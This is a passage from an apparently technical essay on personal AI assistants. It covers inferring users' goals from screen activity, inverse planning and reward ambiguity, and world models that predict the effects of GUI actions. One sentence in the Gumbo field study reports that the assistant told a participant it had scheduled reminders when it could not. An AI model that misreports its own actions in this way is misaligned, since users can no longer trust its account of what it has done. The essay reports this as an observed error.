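Here pᵢ is the confidence of statement i, and yᵢ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a confidence of 0.5 for every statement scores 0.25. The full GUM scored 0.17. Giving every statement a confidence of 0.76, the average accuracy, would have scored about 0.18, so the individual confidences added little by this measure. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence, and developers could partly correct it by rescaling the numbers.

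Removing modules hardly changed accuracy, which was 73.28 per cent without Retrieve and 74.41 per cent without both Retrieve and Revise. None of the differences was statistically significant. High accuracy is easy to achieve, since a statement as vague as "is using their computer" would also count as correct. The Brier score, however, worsened to 0.36 when Revise ran without Retrieve. Participants also preferred the full system's statements in 62 per cent of comparisons, against 46 and 42 per cent for the reduced versions. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that related e-mails are often far apart, so a system that revises only its latest statements misses the connection.

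Most of the participants came from one academic institution, and their median age was 26. A study of this size can show that a method works for some people and reveal typical errors, but it cannot establish an error rate for people with very different inboxes or rank versions whose scores differ by two points.

### Five days with Gumbo

Five people then ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days. It only collected observations on the first day, then also made suggestions when it estimated that they were worth the interruption. Participants judged 79 per cent of the sampled statements accurate. The Brier score was 0.28, again mainly because of low confidence. The paper calls this calibrated, but giving every statement a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better.

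The five participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. One participant received a plan for moving house that took account of the budget, the roommate and the moving date, although half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English. About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but failed in execution. Gumbo told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, although it could not do so. Two of the five asked to keep the system, but with so few people, that result is consistent with anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent of users wanting to keep it. All five knew the researchers or someone the researchers knew, and one said they would never have installed the system without knowing and trusting the researcher.

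### From single cases to one user's intentions

The GUM describes what a person is like, but an assistant also needs to know when that person wants help. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Coco, a desktop assistant. A model on the user's hardware reads the screen continuously. At each step it writes an observation, the user's likely immediate goal, a reason for or against offering help, and a yes-or-no decision. Coco turns the observations into GUM-style propositions, then uses the latest observations and the most relevant propositions as background for the next decision.

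Coco learns from how the user responds. It treats accepting an offer as approval and dismissing one as rejection. The model also searches past activity for missed opportunities to help, such as a task the user kept repeating or eventually took to a chatbot. In one version, a language model examines wrong decisions and proposes rules about this user. A second step then adds, refines or deletes rules, keeping at most 50. During one author's week with Coco, an early rule was to help when a "TODO" was visible. By the fifth day, Coco had learned to help when the author was filling in a TODO and to stay silent when the author was only reading the document.

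A final step condenses these case-by-case rules into a short account of what the user is trying to achieve and what help they prefer. Each statement must be based on specific rules and include important exceptions, and frequent use of a program must not be counted as a preference. Users can read the account to review what Coco has learned. The reported comparisons don't isolate the account's effect on Coco's decisions, so its accuracy remains untested.

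For the main comparison, Shao and colleagues used recorded computer sessions and four invented personas, and a language model decided when each persona would want help. They compared Coco with the same model without adaptation, a version given a profile summarised from the training data, and a version given the persona's actual description. The table shows results for Qwen-3.5-9B. F1 combines the share of needs the system detected with the share of its offers that were wanted, and a perfect score is 1.

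| System | Average F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.19 | 4.7% |
| Summarised profile | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| Actual persona description | 0.39 | 16.0% |
| Coco with learned rules | 0.48 | 24.9% |

Coco's advantage over using a correct description of the persona suggests that examples of a person's reactions contain information missing from a short profile. But F1 favours systems that offer help often here. A program that offered help at every moment would score about 0.44, despite raising a false alarm whenever the user needed nothing. Coco's gains over the unadapted model also came almost entirely from the two personas who wanted help often. F1 stayed at 0.39 for a persona who mainly wanted guidance when stuck, and rose only from 0.18 to 0.21 for one who wanted occasional drafts.

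The accumulated background helped Coco, whose F1 fell from 0.48 to 0.39 without it. On LoCoMo, which tests memory for long conversations, Coco's memory scored 95 per cent with GPT-5.5, compared with 77 per cent for Mem0 and 94 per cent for reading the whole conversation. On LongMemEval, Coco's memory scored 82 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for reading everything.

Ten people also used Coco for a week of ordinary work. The researchers calculated an approximate F1 score from ratings, dismissals and direct requests for help, and it rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, Coco made no helpful suggestions to six of the ten. There was no comparison group using a version that did not learn, so part of the rise may come from participants getting used to Coco. The score also misses occasions when someone wanted help but did not ask for it.

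### Predicting what the user will do next

A user model that captures someone's habits should help predict their next actions. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a month of phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time. Its system, LongNAP, reads a person's last 16 actions, searches its earlier reasoning about that person and predicts the next eight actions. An action covers about 15 seconds on average, so LongNAP predicts roughly two minutes ahead. Training rewards the system when its prediction resembles what the person then did.

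A language model scored LongNAP's predictions at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those of the best alternative, Gemini 3.0 Flash with retrieval, at 0.27. Only 17.1 per cent of LongNAP's predictions largely matched what happened next. That rose to about 26 per cent for its most confident predictions, so an assistant that acted only on those would still be wrong about three times in four. Scores for individual users ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, and one of the two most predictable people used the phone almost exclusively to fill in surveys.

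Broader predictions are easier. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 90 phone users who had described their intentions when switching apps. After training, its best model correctly predicted which of about 120 categories the user's next intention belonged to in 54.2 per cent of cases. All the models tested are old, so newer ones may do better. But even a perfect prediction of what users will do would not show what would help them. If someone habitually puts off work, an assistant can easily predict that they will do it again, but acting on that prediction would help them procrastinate.

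### What observation misses

Gumbo's participants noticed that it had no information about what they did on their phones, and one person in the e-mail study said the account was not representative of their life. In the flight example, if the user settled the meeting with the client by phone, the assistant would still treat the clash as unresolved.

Activity on the screen may also come from someone else. If a partner borrows the laptop to plan a trip, the system will probably record the trip as the owner's interest. None of these studies tested shared devices. The nearest evidence is a case in which the GUM inferred the recipient's interests from a phishing e-mail, with fairly high confidence.

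Even when the right person is at the keyboard, an action rarely shows why they took it. The user may have closed the page for the 20:00 flight because the flight was too late or too expensive, or because the doorbell rang. *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) found a similar difficulty in conversations with simulated users. GPT-5 scored 79.5 out of 100 at recognising intentions that the users stated and 52.2 for unstated ones. Summarising the user's preferences after each conversation improved some models but not others.

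*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to infer the reasons for a user's behaviour by linking observations that seem unrelated. It first looks for patterns and tensions within each day, then for patterns across days. Nine people compared its statements with a GUM's in 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. The new statements scored much higher on revealing something important about the person (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower on accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant, but with only nine people a real drop could easily go undetected. People's agreement with statements about their character is also weak evidence that the statements are accurate, since people recognise themselves in horoscopes.

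The system's errors show how it can misinterpret behaviour. It treated one participant's cooking with friends as a problem for his research. He agreed that the two competed for time but didn't think this was bad. The system observed another participant only during spring break and took her holiday behaviour as typical.

Some statements are accurate but unwelcome. The GUM correctly inferred that one person was struggling to fix bugs and that another was unhappy at work. The first found such statements judgmental, while a third participant felt "validated" by one about stress. A fourth wanted to hide any statements about ability, even true ones, and see only the suggestions. Hiding them would spare people's feelings, but users cannot correct what they do not see, as with the gaps in ChatGPT's memory summary. Coco's interface instead shows each learned preference with the examples behind it,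 so that the user can keep, edit or reject it. Shao and colleagues switched off editing during their study, so it is not yet clear how many people would edit their preferences.

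## Inferring goals from actions, and why the answer is underdetermined

An assistant can infer a user's goals from their actions only if it assumes something about how goals lead to actions. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals. The assistant can then reason backwards from an action to the goals that would have made it a sensible choice.

### Planning in reverse

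A woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to her destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand that nobody noticed, such as posting a letter. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum use this example in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) to show how much people read into a few movements. They call inferring a goal from actions "inverse planning", because planning leads from a goal to actions.

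Inverse planning needs a model of how people choose. Baker and colleagues assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | g) ∝ exp(β Q(a, g))

Here P(a | g) is the probability that a person with goal g takes action a. Q(a, g) is the value of the action for that goal, including its later consequences, and exp is the exponential function. The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 every action is equally likely whatever the goal, and at a very high β the person almost always takes the best one. Someone who chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same form. Bayes' rule then turns the model around, with the action as the evidence:

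P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g)

If there are several actions, the assistant repeats the step for each.

To find out whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. At pauses in the animations, participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B. When the dot went around the wall anyway, participants quickly lowered their estimate for B, since anyone heading there would have used the gap. The model's estimates were very similar. The best-fitting version allowed the goal to change along the way. However, unlike an assistant watching someone's working day, the participants could see every goal and every route.

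Ng and Russell posed a more general problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal, reversing reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. As well as a destination, a reward function can express trade-offs, such as how much a free evening is worth to the user compared with a rebooking fee. The assistant can also use the reward function as a guide in situations where it has never observed the user.

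### The moved flight in numbers

Suppose the assistant considers two goals for the user whose flight has moved: "keep the meeting, change the flight" and "keep the flight, move the meeting". Each starts with a probability of 0.5. The user can search for later flights or open the meeting invitation. Let Q be 1 for the action that fits the goal and 0 for the other.

With β = 2, a user who wants to change the flight will search for flights with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. A user who wants to move the meeting will search for flights with probability 0.12. Since the two goals were equally likely at first, seeing one flight search raises the probability that the user wants to change the flight from 0.5 to 0.88. The table gives this probability for other observations and for a less reliable user.

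| What the user does | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches once for later flights | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Searches twice | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Searches once, then opens the invitation | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both columns use the same observations. After two searches, an assistant that assumes the user acts deliberately is almost certain of one goal, while an assistant that expects many stray clicks still gives the other goal a probability of more than one in four.

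The assistant can treat β as unknown too. If it gives each of the two values a probability of 0.5, two searches raise the probability of the first goal to 0.88. A search followed by a look at the invitation does not change the probability of either goal, but it raises the probability of β = 0.5 to 0.69, because a reliable user would seldom do both. However, β and Q appear in the formula only as a product, so a careful user with a mild preference (β = 2, Q = 1) makes exactly the same choices as a careless user with a strong one (β = 0.5, Q = 4), and the assistant cannot tell them apart.

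The values of Q are also guesses. Someone who hopes to move the meeting may first check the later flights as a fallback. If the search is worth 0.5 for that goal instead of 0, a single search at β = 2 gives 0.77 instead of 0.88. The second search should also count for much less if the user searched again only because the page had failed to load.

An incomplete list of goals causes more trouble, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list. If the user wants to send a colleague to the meeting and take the 15:00 flight, but the list omits that goal, the assistant can become nearly certain of a goal the user does not have. Patel and Chernova (2026) point out in *Robots That Take Initiative* that existing goal-inference methods for household robots need a full list of possible goals and past actions labelled with the correct goals. Their system, GAP, uses a language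 model to write and revise the list from activity logs. It also reserves a small probability for actions that belong to no known goal.

### Adding what the user says

Suppose that after one search the user writes, "Can you find another time?", which could refer to the flight or the meeting. Suppose also that users who want to move the meeting write such a message with probability 0.3, and users who want to change the flight do so with probability 0.1. At β = 2, the message lowers the probability that the user wants to change the flight from 0.88 to 0.71. At β = 0.5, it lowers it from 0.62 to 0.35. Given the same search and message, the assistant with β = 2 would start comparing flights, while the one with β = 0.5 would look for a free slot in the calendar.

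Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS that infers a person's goal from both their actions and their words. They treat the situation as an assistance game in which the person makes a plan for both players, carries out one part and mentions a few important steps aloud. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out a joint plan, and a language model estimates how likely the person's words would be given that plan. CLIPS combines this estimate with the probability of the person's actions to update its belief about the goal, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. In one of the household problems, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the number of plates indicates how many of each to bring.

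CLIPS does not use its own behaviour as evidence about the person. If it did, it might infer from its own inaction so far that the person must have a goal that needs no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles, in which the person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 household problems. The table shows the average probability each version assigned to the true goal.

| Evidence used | Puzzles | Household problems |
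|---|---|---|
| Actions and language | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Language only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A blind guess among four gems would score 0.25, so the actions alone helped very little in the puzzles. They became useful when there was also an instruction that they could clarify. People who saw the same puzzles gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and their judgements correlated closely with CLIPS's estimates (0.93). GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images, scored 0.29, but today's models may well do better.

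Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the problems to vary how much the actions and words reveal, so the size of the gain would be different with ordinary e-mail. CLIPS also checks every combination of goal and plan, which soon becomes impossible when a person could want almost anything.

### Unstated goals and language models

An assistant built on a language model usually reads the evidence and writes down a guess at the user's goal, rather than working through a list of possible goals. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested such guesses on smart-glasses recordings of 348 participants acting out scripted situations. In one, a participant put an object in the recycling bin while another kind of object lay in front of them, and the goal was to look up whether the second object could go in too. With four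 goals to choose from, the best model picked the right one 84 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for people. When the models had to write the goal themselves, even the better ones produced a relevant goal only 55 per cent of the time. That task is closer to an assistant's real work, because an assistant isn't given four options. The models tested, including GPT-4.1, are now well behind the best.

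In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 67.5 hours of 54 novices using programs such as PowerPoint and Photoshop while saying what they were thinking. The models saw only the screen, and the researchers used the spoken comments to establish the right answers. A user who keeps pressing "undo" may be confused or may be refining a design, and both look much the same on screen. Accuracy was only 44.6 per cent for identifying which of nine states a user was in, such as exploring or being frustrated, and 55.0 per cent for predicting whether and how the user needed help. When the researchers supplied the user's state and intention, the weakest model's accuracy on help rose by 50.2 percentage points. This suggests that much of the difficulty is working out what the person is trying to do. But the intentions and the right answers about help came from the same spoken comments, so the intentions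 may have revealed some of the answers.

Long-term records can fill in part of what a user leaves unsaid. *PersonalAlign* (2026) defines a task in which phone agents use these records to restore preferences missing from an instruction and to anticipate routines without any instruction. Its test removes only preferences that the agent could recover from the user's records, so it doesn't cover new wishes or those that have left no trace on the phone.

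People do not always agree on these answers either. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) cites a study in which people described the intention behind the same recorded sessions. Their descriptions matched in 80 per cent of web sessions and 76 per cent of phone sessions, so some of the models' apparent errors are probably reasonable interpretations of ambiguous recordings.

All these tests use fixed recordings, in which the user cannot react to the assistant. Patel and Chernova tested two household robot systems that predict a user's next actions without estimating goals. On recorded behaviour, the systems had F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.68. When they acted in a simulated home, with a simulated user who could accept, undo or correct their actions, the scores fell to 0.22 and almost zero. The weaker system created far more work than it saved. In the same simulation, GAP, which estimates goals, scored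 0.39, and a system that knew the user's future actions scored 0.62. An estimate of the user's goal can stay correct after a mistake that makes a forecast of the next movement wrong, because a user who moves a misplaced bowl is still making breakfast. However, GAP also learns not to repeat actions the user has rejected, so goal inference may not explain all of its advantage. The simulated user was a language model, and real people may react differently.

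### Many rewards for one behaviour

Newer models will improve on these scores, but some theoretical objections to goal inference would apply even to a model that predicted the user perfectly.

Ng and Russell pointed out in their original paper that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives an answer, but the rule comes from the researchers, not from the behaviour. Under Boltzmann rationality, someone to whom nothing mattered would act at random, so any consistent pattern of choice is evidence against the zero reward.

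Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the user's ranking of the options unchanged. Observing the user in more varied situations resolves other ambiguity. A user who always books direct flights may want to save time or may be afraid of missing a connection, and their choice on a day when the connecting flight is faster can show which.

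*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The assistant sees only the behaviour, p(R). Even if it knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, it could not work out R and p from this, because for any reward function there is some planner that produces the same behaviour.

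A user who gives up a free evening to keep a client meeting may want to keep the client and choose sensibly. The user could just as well want to lose the client but always choose whatever serves that wish least, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict the same bookings, however long the assistant observes the user.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest account, does not pick out the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. An account in which the person is rewarded for doing exactly what they do needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The account in which the person wants the opposite and always chooses badly is about as short as the sensible one, since it only reverses the sign of the planner and the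 reward. The sensible account is probably longer than empty accounts such as the first, because it has to describe human biases. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that favours the sensible account, so this part of the argument holds only for what they call "reasonable" languages.

An assistant that chooses the wrong account of a user's behaviour can serve that user badly. Regret is the reward the user loses because the assistant did not act in the best way. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function consistent with the user's behaviour would make its regret at least half of the maximum possible regret.

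In practice, no developer would build an assistant that seriously considers whether its user is trying to lose clients. But ruling that out requires an assumption about people that the user's behaviour could never confirm. Milder versions of the problem will come up all the time. If a user keeps booking late flights and complaining about them, the assistant has to decide whether the user is willing to put up with the flights or is making a mistake it should help to prevent.

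### Errors in the model of the person

Goal inference can also fail when its assumptions are ordinary, as Steinhardt and Evans show in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes people know the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting passwords, it may conclude that they intend to keep resetting them. In the case of the moved flight, a user who has not read the airline's e-mail may open the invitation just to check the address. An assistant that assumes the user knows about the new departure time will take this as a sign that they want to move the meeting.

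Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case in which Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. Two programs estimate from her actions how much she cares about finishing. The first assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational. After six idle days, it assigns a very high probability to finishing mattering less to her than avoiding the work. When she does the work on the final day, it attributes the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. The second program allows for hyperbolic discounting, which here means that Alice may give too much weight to immediate discomfort. It never assigns a high probability to her not caring. An assistant that relied on the first program might take the paper off her task list three days before the deadline.

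Boltzmann rationality fails here because it treats mistakes as random, so they should cancel out over time. Procrastination pushes each day's choice in the same direction, so the first program wrongly interprets it as a preference.

Tests of prediction may not reveal such an error. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work will be right 99 per cent of the time, and a model with the right goal but a few wrong details may score lower. A developer who picks the user model with the best predictions would then pick the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to object that a model with the right goal should also predict the details of the work better, but they are not fully convinced. They note that in language modelling, simple statistical models predicted the next word better than models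 that included the tree structure linguists find in sentences.

### What unlimited data would leave open

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that watching someone like Alice for longer would not be enough to work out what she wants. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to use these to find any reasonable account of what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open.

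The table would show that Alice finishes on day nine, so nobody would conclude that she was never going to write the paper. But it would not mark her eight idle days as a mistake. To help her do better, an assistant must know which of her choices to keep and which to correct, and it cannot learn this from even a perfect prediction of her behaviour. Christiano therefore considers modelling a person's mistakes the main part of the problem. He doubts that writing down such a model would be easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. Progress in cognitive science might even show that the question has no well-defined answer.

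This argument applies only where the assistant is supposed to improve on the user's judgement. Christiano agrees that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is good enough. His example is driving from one place to another. Changing a flight is probably narrow enough too, but managing someone's savings or career over several years is not.

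### Ways around the problem

None of the usual replies refutes these arguments. They reduce what the assistant has to infer from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. A developer makes one by treating Alice's hyperbolic discounting as an error that the assistant should help her overcome. People often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so they must already share many such assumptions. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of them. They can still be wrong for a particular person, as when a system classed the researcher's cooking with friends as a problem for his work.

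Users can also say what they want, but strictly speaking, Christiano's argument still applies. His table would include everything Alice might say, and the assistant would still need a model of when people's words match their wishes. In practice, such a model is much easier to get right for some subjects than for others. People usually know whether they want to keep a meeting on Thursday, but they are probably less reliable about how often they will go to the gym next year.

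If the user has said nothing, the assistant can ask. Suppose it asks whether the meeting should stay where it is, and users answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After one flight search, the probability of the first goal is 0.88 with β = 2 and 0.62 with β = 0.5. A "yes" raises these figures to 0.99 and 0.97, so the result now barely depends on β. CLIPS cannot use questions this way, because its rule for choosing actions ignores what the assistant might learn from them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extending it to plan ahead for changes in its own belief. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how serious a mistake would be, and asking does not help if users do not know what they want.

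Finally, the assistant can limit itself to the task in hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a program can learn to perform almost as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. Likewise, an assistant rebooking a flight only needs to know whether its user wants to keep a particular meeting, not how they rank career against family in general. However, the proof only guarantees that the program will perform about as well as the person it learns from, so an assistant that learned from Alice would learn to start on the last day.

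### What a person does, says, endorses and benefits from

Solving the inference problem would not settle what the assistant should infer. "What the user wants" can mean what a person does, what they say, what they would endorse on reflection or what is good for them, and these can conflict.

Going beyond the simulation, suppose Alice spends her evenings watching a series. On day six, she tells her assistant to stop reminding her about the paper. If she thought it over calmly, she would want the reminders to continue, because she has regretted every last-minute rush. But she is exhausted, and the best thing for her would be to ask for two more weeks. She would reject this even after careful thought, because she is proud of never having missed a deadline.

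An assistant guided by what she does will play the next episode. One guided by what she says will turn off the reminders, while one guided by what she would endorse will keep them on. An assistant that aims to benefit her will draft a request for an extension.

Some of these aims are much easier to find evidence for than others. Activity logs record what Alice does, and her messages record what she says. To find out what she would endorse, the assistant could ask her, before the next deadline approaches, whether it should obey if she tells it to stop reminding her. Her answer would not be final, because an assistant that talks to her every day can also change what she endorses. To judge what benefits her, the assistant needs facts about her health and a view of what makes a life go well, and it may be wrong about both.

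The further the assistant moves from what Alice has told it, the more it substitutes its own judgement for hers. Here it seems best to turn off the reminders as she asked, mention once that three days are left and that she could request an extension, and leave the decision to her. This is a judgement about how to treat people, which the assistant could not infer from any amount of data about Alice's evenings.

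## Predicting the effects of an action on apps, accounts and the person

Suppose the assistant has correctly concluded that its user wants to keep the client meeting and fly home later. It still has to change the booking, and one click will use up the only free change. With a world model, it can predict the result of that click before making it. The airline's website responds much the same way to everyone, so a model can learn its behaviour from other people's bookings. The user's reaction is harder to predict. They may be content to land at 22:00, or they may come back an hour after the change and ask for a different flight, when changing again costs money. Researchers have built and tested many world models of software, but models of particular people are mostly still proposals.

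### From the current screen to the next one

A world model of software predicts the state of a page or app after a proposed action, such as clicking a certain button. Its input is the action and the current state, usually as a screenshot. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares four forms this prediction can take. The model can describe in words only what will change, describe the whole next screen in words, write code that a browser renders as an image of the screen, or generate the image directly.

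If the assistant proposes to select the 20:00 flight, a text description of the predicted change might read "the fee shows as zero and a Confirm button appears". Such descriptions are short and contain what matters, but they work badly when the next screen has nothing in common with the current one. *MobileDreamer* (2026) points out that they also omit the positions of buttons, which an agent needs in order to press them. Images keep the layout, but image generators are slow and render text poorly, so a departure time may be illegible. On a measure of how well the predicted screen elements matched the real ones, Xu and colleagues' image generator scored 32 and their code-writing model scored 79. However, code cannot reproduce photographs, and text descriptions held up better when agents worked in unfamiliar apps.

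Drawing the whole predicted screen also takes more computation than choosing an action requires. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) therefore predicts an action's consequences as internal numbers rather than as words or a picture. Presumably, people can't read these predictions to check them.

The training data are recorded transitions, each consisting of a screen, an action and the screen that followed. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, collected 3.1 million of them with a program that explored public websites by clicking, typing and selecting options. A language model that could read images described what had changed between each pair of screenshots. A smaller model then learned to write that description from the first screenshot and the action alone, so it can miss the same kinds of changes that the larger model missed.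 Xu and colleagues filter out some noisy transitions by showing a model both screens and asking for five plausible actions. They keep a transition only if the recorded action is among the five.

### Simulating several actions and choosing one

WebDreamer, built by Gu and colleagues, was an early demonstration of how an agent can use such predictions. At each step, a language model proposes several actions and discards those that look irrelevant. For each remaining action, the world model describes the likely result. In a separate call, a language model then rates whether the task would be complete (1), on track (0.5) or going wrong (0). WebDreamer averages the ratings over several simulations, carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

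In one example, the agent is shopping for a disk. It can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. Clicking "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8. Three ratings of 1 and two of 0.5 would give that average.

The scoring step depends on the assistant's estimate of what its user wants. If the score only measures whether the flight has been changed, confirming the 20:00 flight gets the top score even if the user would hate to be home so late. Predicting the website's response perfectly would not help, because the assistant is scoring against the wrong goal.

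With GPT-4o in all roles, WebDreamer completed 37 of 100 tasks on real websites, compared with 26 for an agent that acted without simulating. With only 100 tasks, chance could explain part of that gap, but WebDreamer also did better on two other tests. To check whether the benefit came simply from reconsidering the options, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the model score the proposed actions directly. Most of the improvement disappeared. The smaller trained model completed 35 of the 100 tasks, up from 31 before training.

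GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, and a stronger agent may already predict much of what a separate world model would add. More recent tests show smaller gains. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, trained a model of Word, Excel and PowerPoint on recorded sessions. It describes in words how an action would change the screen, then edits the screenshot to match. When the task is to protect a workbook with a password, the agent can compare the predicted results of several clicks and find that only "Protect Workbook" leads toward that goal. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, tested agents on 116 Android tasks with and without a world model that writes screens as code.

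| Test | Agent | Without world model | With world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, real websites | GPT-4o | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Guan and colleagues, Office programs | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Guan and colleagues, Office programs | Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0% | 41.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, Android | GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 58.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, Android | Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.4% | 44.8% |

The tests differ too much to compare rows, but a gain of two or three points is modest. For GPT-5.4, it amounts to three more tasks out of 116. More information did not always help. When Guan and colleagues gave four agents both the predicted picture and the predicted text, most did worse than with the picture alone, and two did worse than with no world model. Guan and colleagues suspect that the two predictions sometimes contradicted each other, or that their errors added up.

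Xu and colleagues conclude that predictions are more useful if a phone agent receives them before it settles on an action. They found that phone agents are often so confident that they propose nearly the same action every time, which leaves a world model that checks the proposals afterwards with no real alternatives to choose between.

An agent can also practise inside a world model instead of in real apps, which is attractive because simulated mistakes do no harm. Xu and colleagues trained an agent on simulated sessions. It completed more tasks on a live Android test but became less accurate on a set of recorded tasks, so simulated practice does not help everywhere. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that WebWorld, a 2026 simulator of the open web meant for long sessions, learned from more than a million interactions.

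### Effects that do not appear on the screen

A screenshot can leave out part of the state of an app or account. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) notes that saving a document may not change any visible pixels. The airline's list of flights may look the same whether or not the user still has a free change. An assistant that sends requests directly to the airline's computers has no screen to check. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, explains that such requests change state the agent cannot observe, so it is useful to predict their outcome before sending them.

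Liu and colleagues measured how badly world models handle hidden state. They built 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps. Both situations in a pair have the same current screen and next action, but earlier events differ, so the action has different results. In some pairs, the agent has moved a file and the screen no longer shows where it is. In others, the result depends on the clipboard's contents, the order of a list or the time left on a timer. A model gets credit for a pair only if it predicts both results correctly.

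World models given only the screen and the action got no pairs right, and a larger model or more training data would not change this, because the same input produces the same prediction. Passing the full history of screens and actions directly to the three world models raised the share of correct pairs to between 5 and 16 per cent. Organising the history with memory methods designed for phone agents raised it to between 19 and 37 per cent.

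Lost records caused only some of the remaining errors. In other cases, the memory explicitly recorded that one file had been moved and another left in place after a cancelled operation, and the system still mixed them up. Agent memories track progress on the task ("moved the file, next open the editor"), but predicting an action's effects requires knowing the current state of each object.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small model to read the history and fill in a form with the relevant facts, such as the location of the file. With this form, the world models got between 60 and 77 per cent of pairs right. With the true facts they got between 70 and 89 per cent, so some of the error comes from the world models. The benefit for whole tasks was small, with GPT-5.4 completing about 70 Android tasks instead of 68. Most of those tasks probably do not depend on hidden facts. Hidden facts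 are likely to be a more common problem for a personal assistant, whose bookings, drafts and payments often stay out of view for weeks. In the flight example, the assistant should record that the free change is still available and give the world model that fact for every prediction about the booking.

### Compounding error

A task such as rebooking a flight takes many steps, and a simulation of the whole task has to feed each predicted screen into the next prediction. If each step is right with probability p and errors are independent, the probability that all n steps are right is

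P(all right) = pⁿ

At 95 per cent accuracy per step, a three-step prediction is entirely correct about 86 per cent of the time, and a ten-step prediction only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Even at 99 per cent accuracy per step, about 10 per cent of ten-step predictions contain an error.

Real errors are not independent. Once a simulation goes wrong, its later steps describe pages the agent will never see, so accuracy per step may fall as the simulation continues. Errors can also cluster in a few difficult cases and leave most simulations free of errors, which would make the formula too pessimistic. Some errors, such as a wrong guess about an advert, are harmless.

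WebDreamer fit the general pattern and did best when it looked one step ahead. Looking two or three steps ahead was still better than not simulating, but by a smaller margin. Gu and colleagues traced this mainly to the actions the model generated for the later steps, which tended to rely on a helpful button even when the page it had just predicted didn't have one. Every option then seemed to lead to success, so the scores no longer separated good first steps from bad ones.

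After each action, the assistant looks at the real page before predicting the next step, so an error in one prediction does not carry over into the next. This works as long as the assistant can recover from a wrong step, so it does not help if that step confirmed a booking.

### When an action cannot be undone

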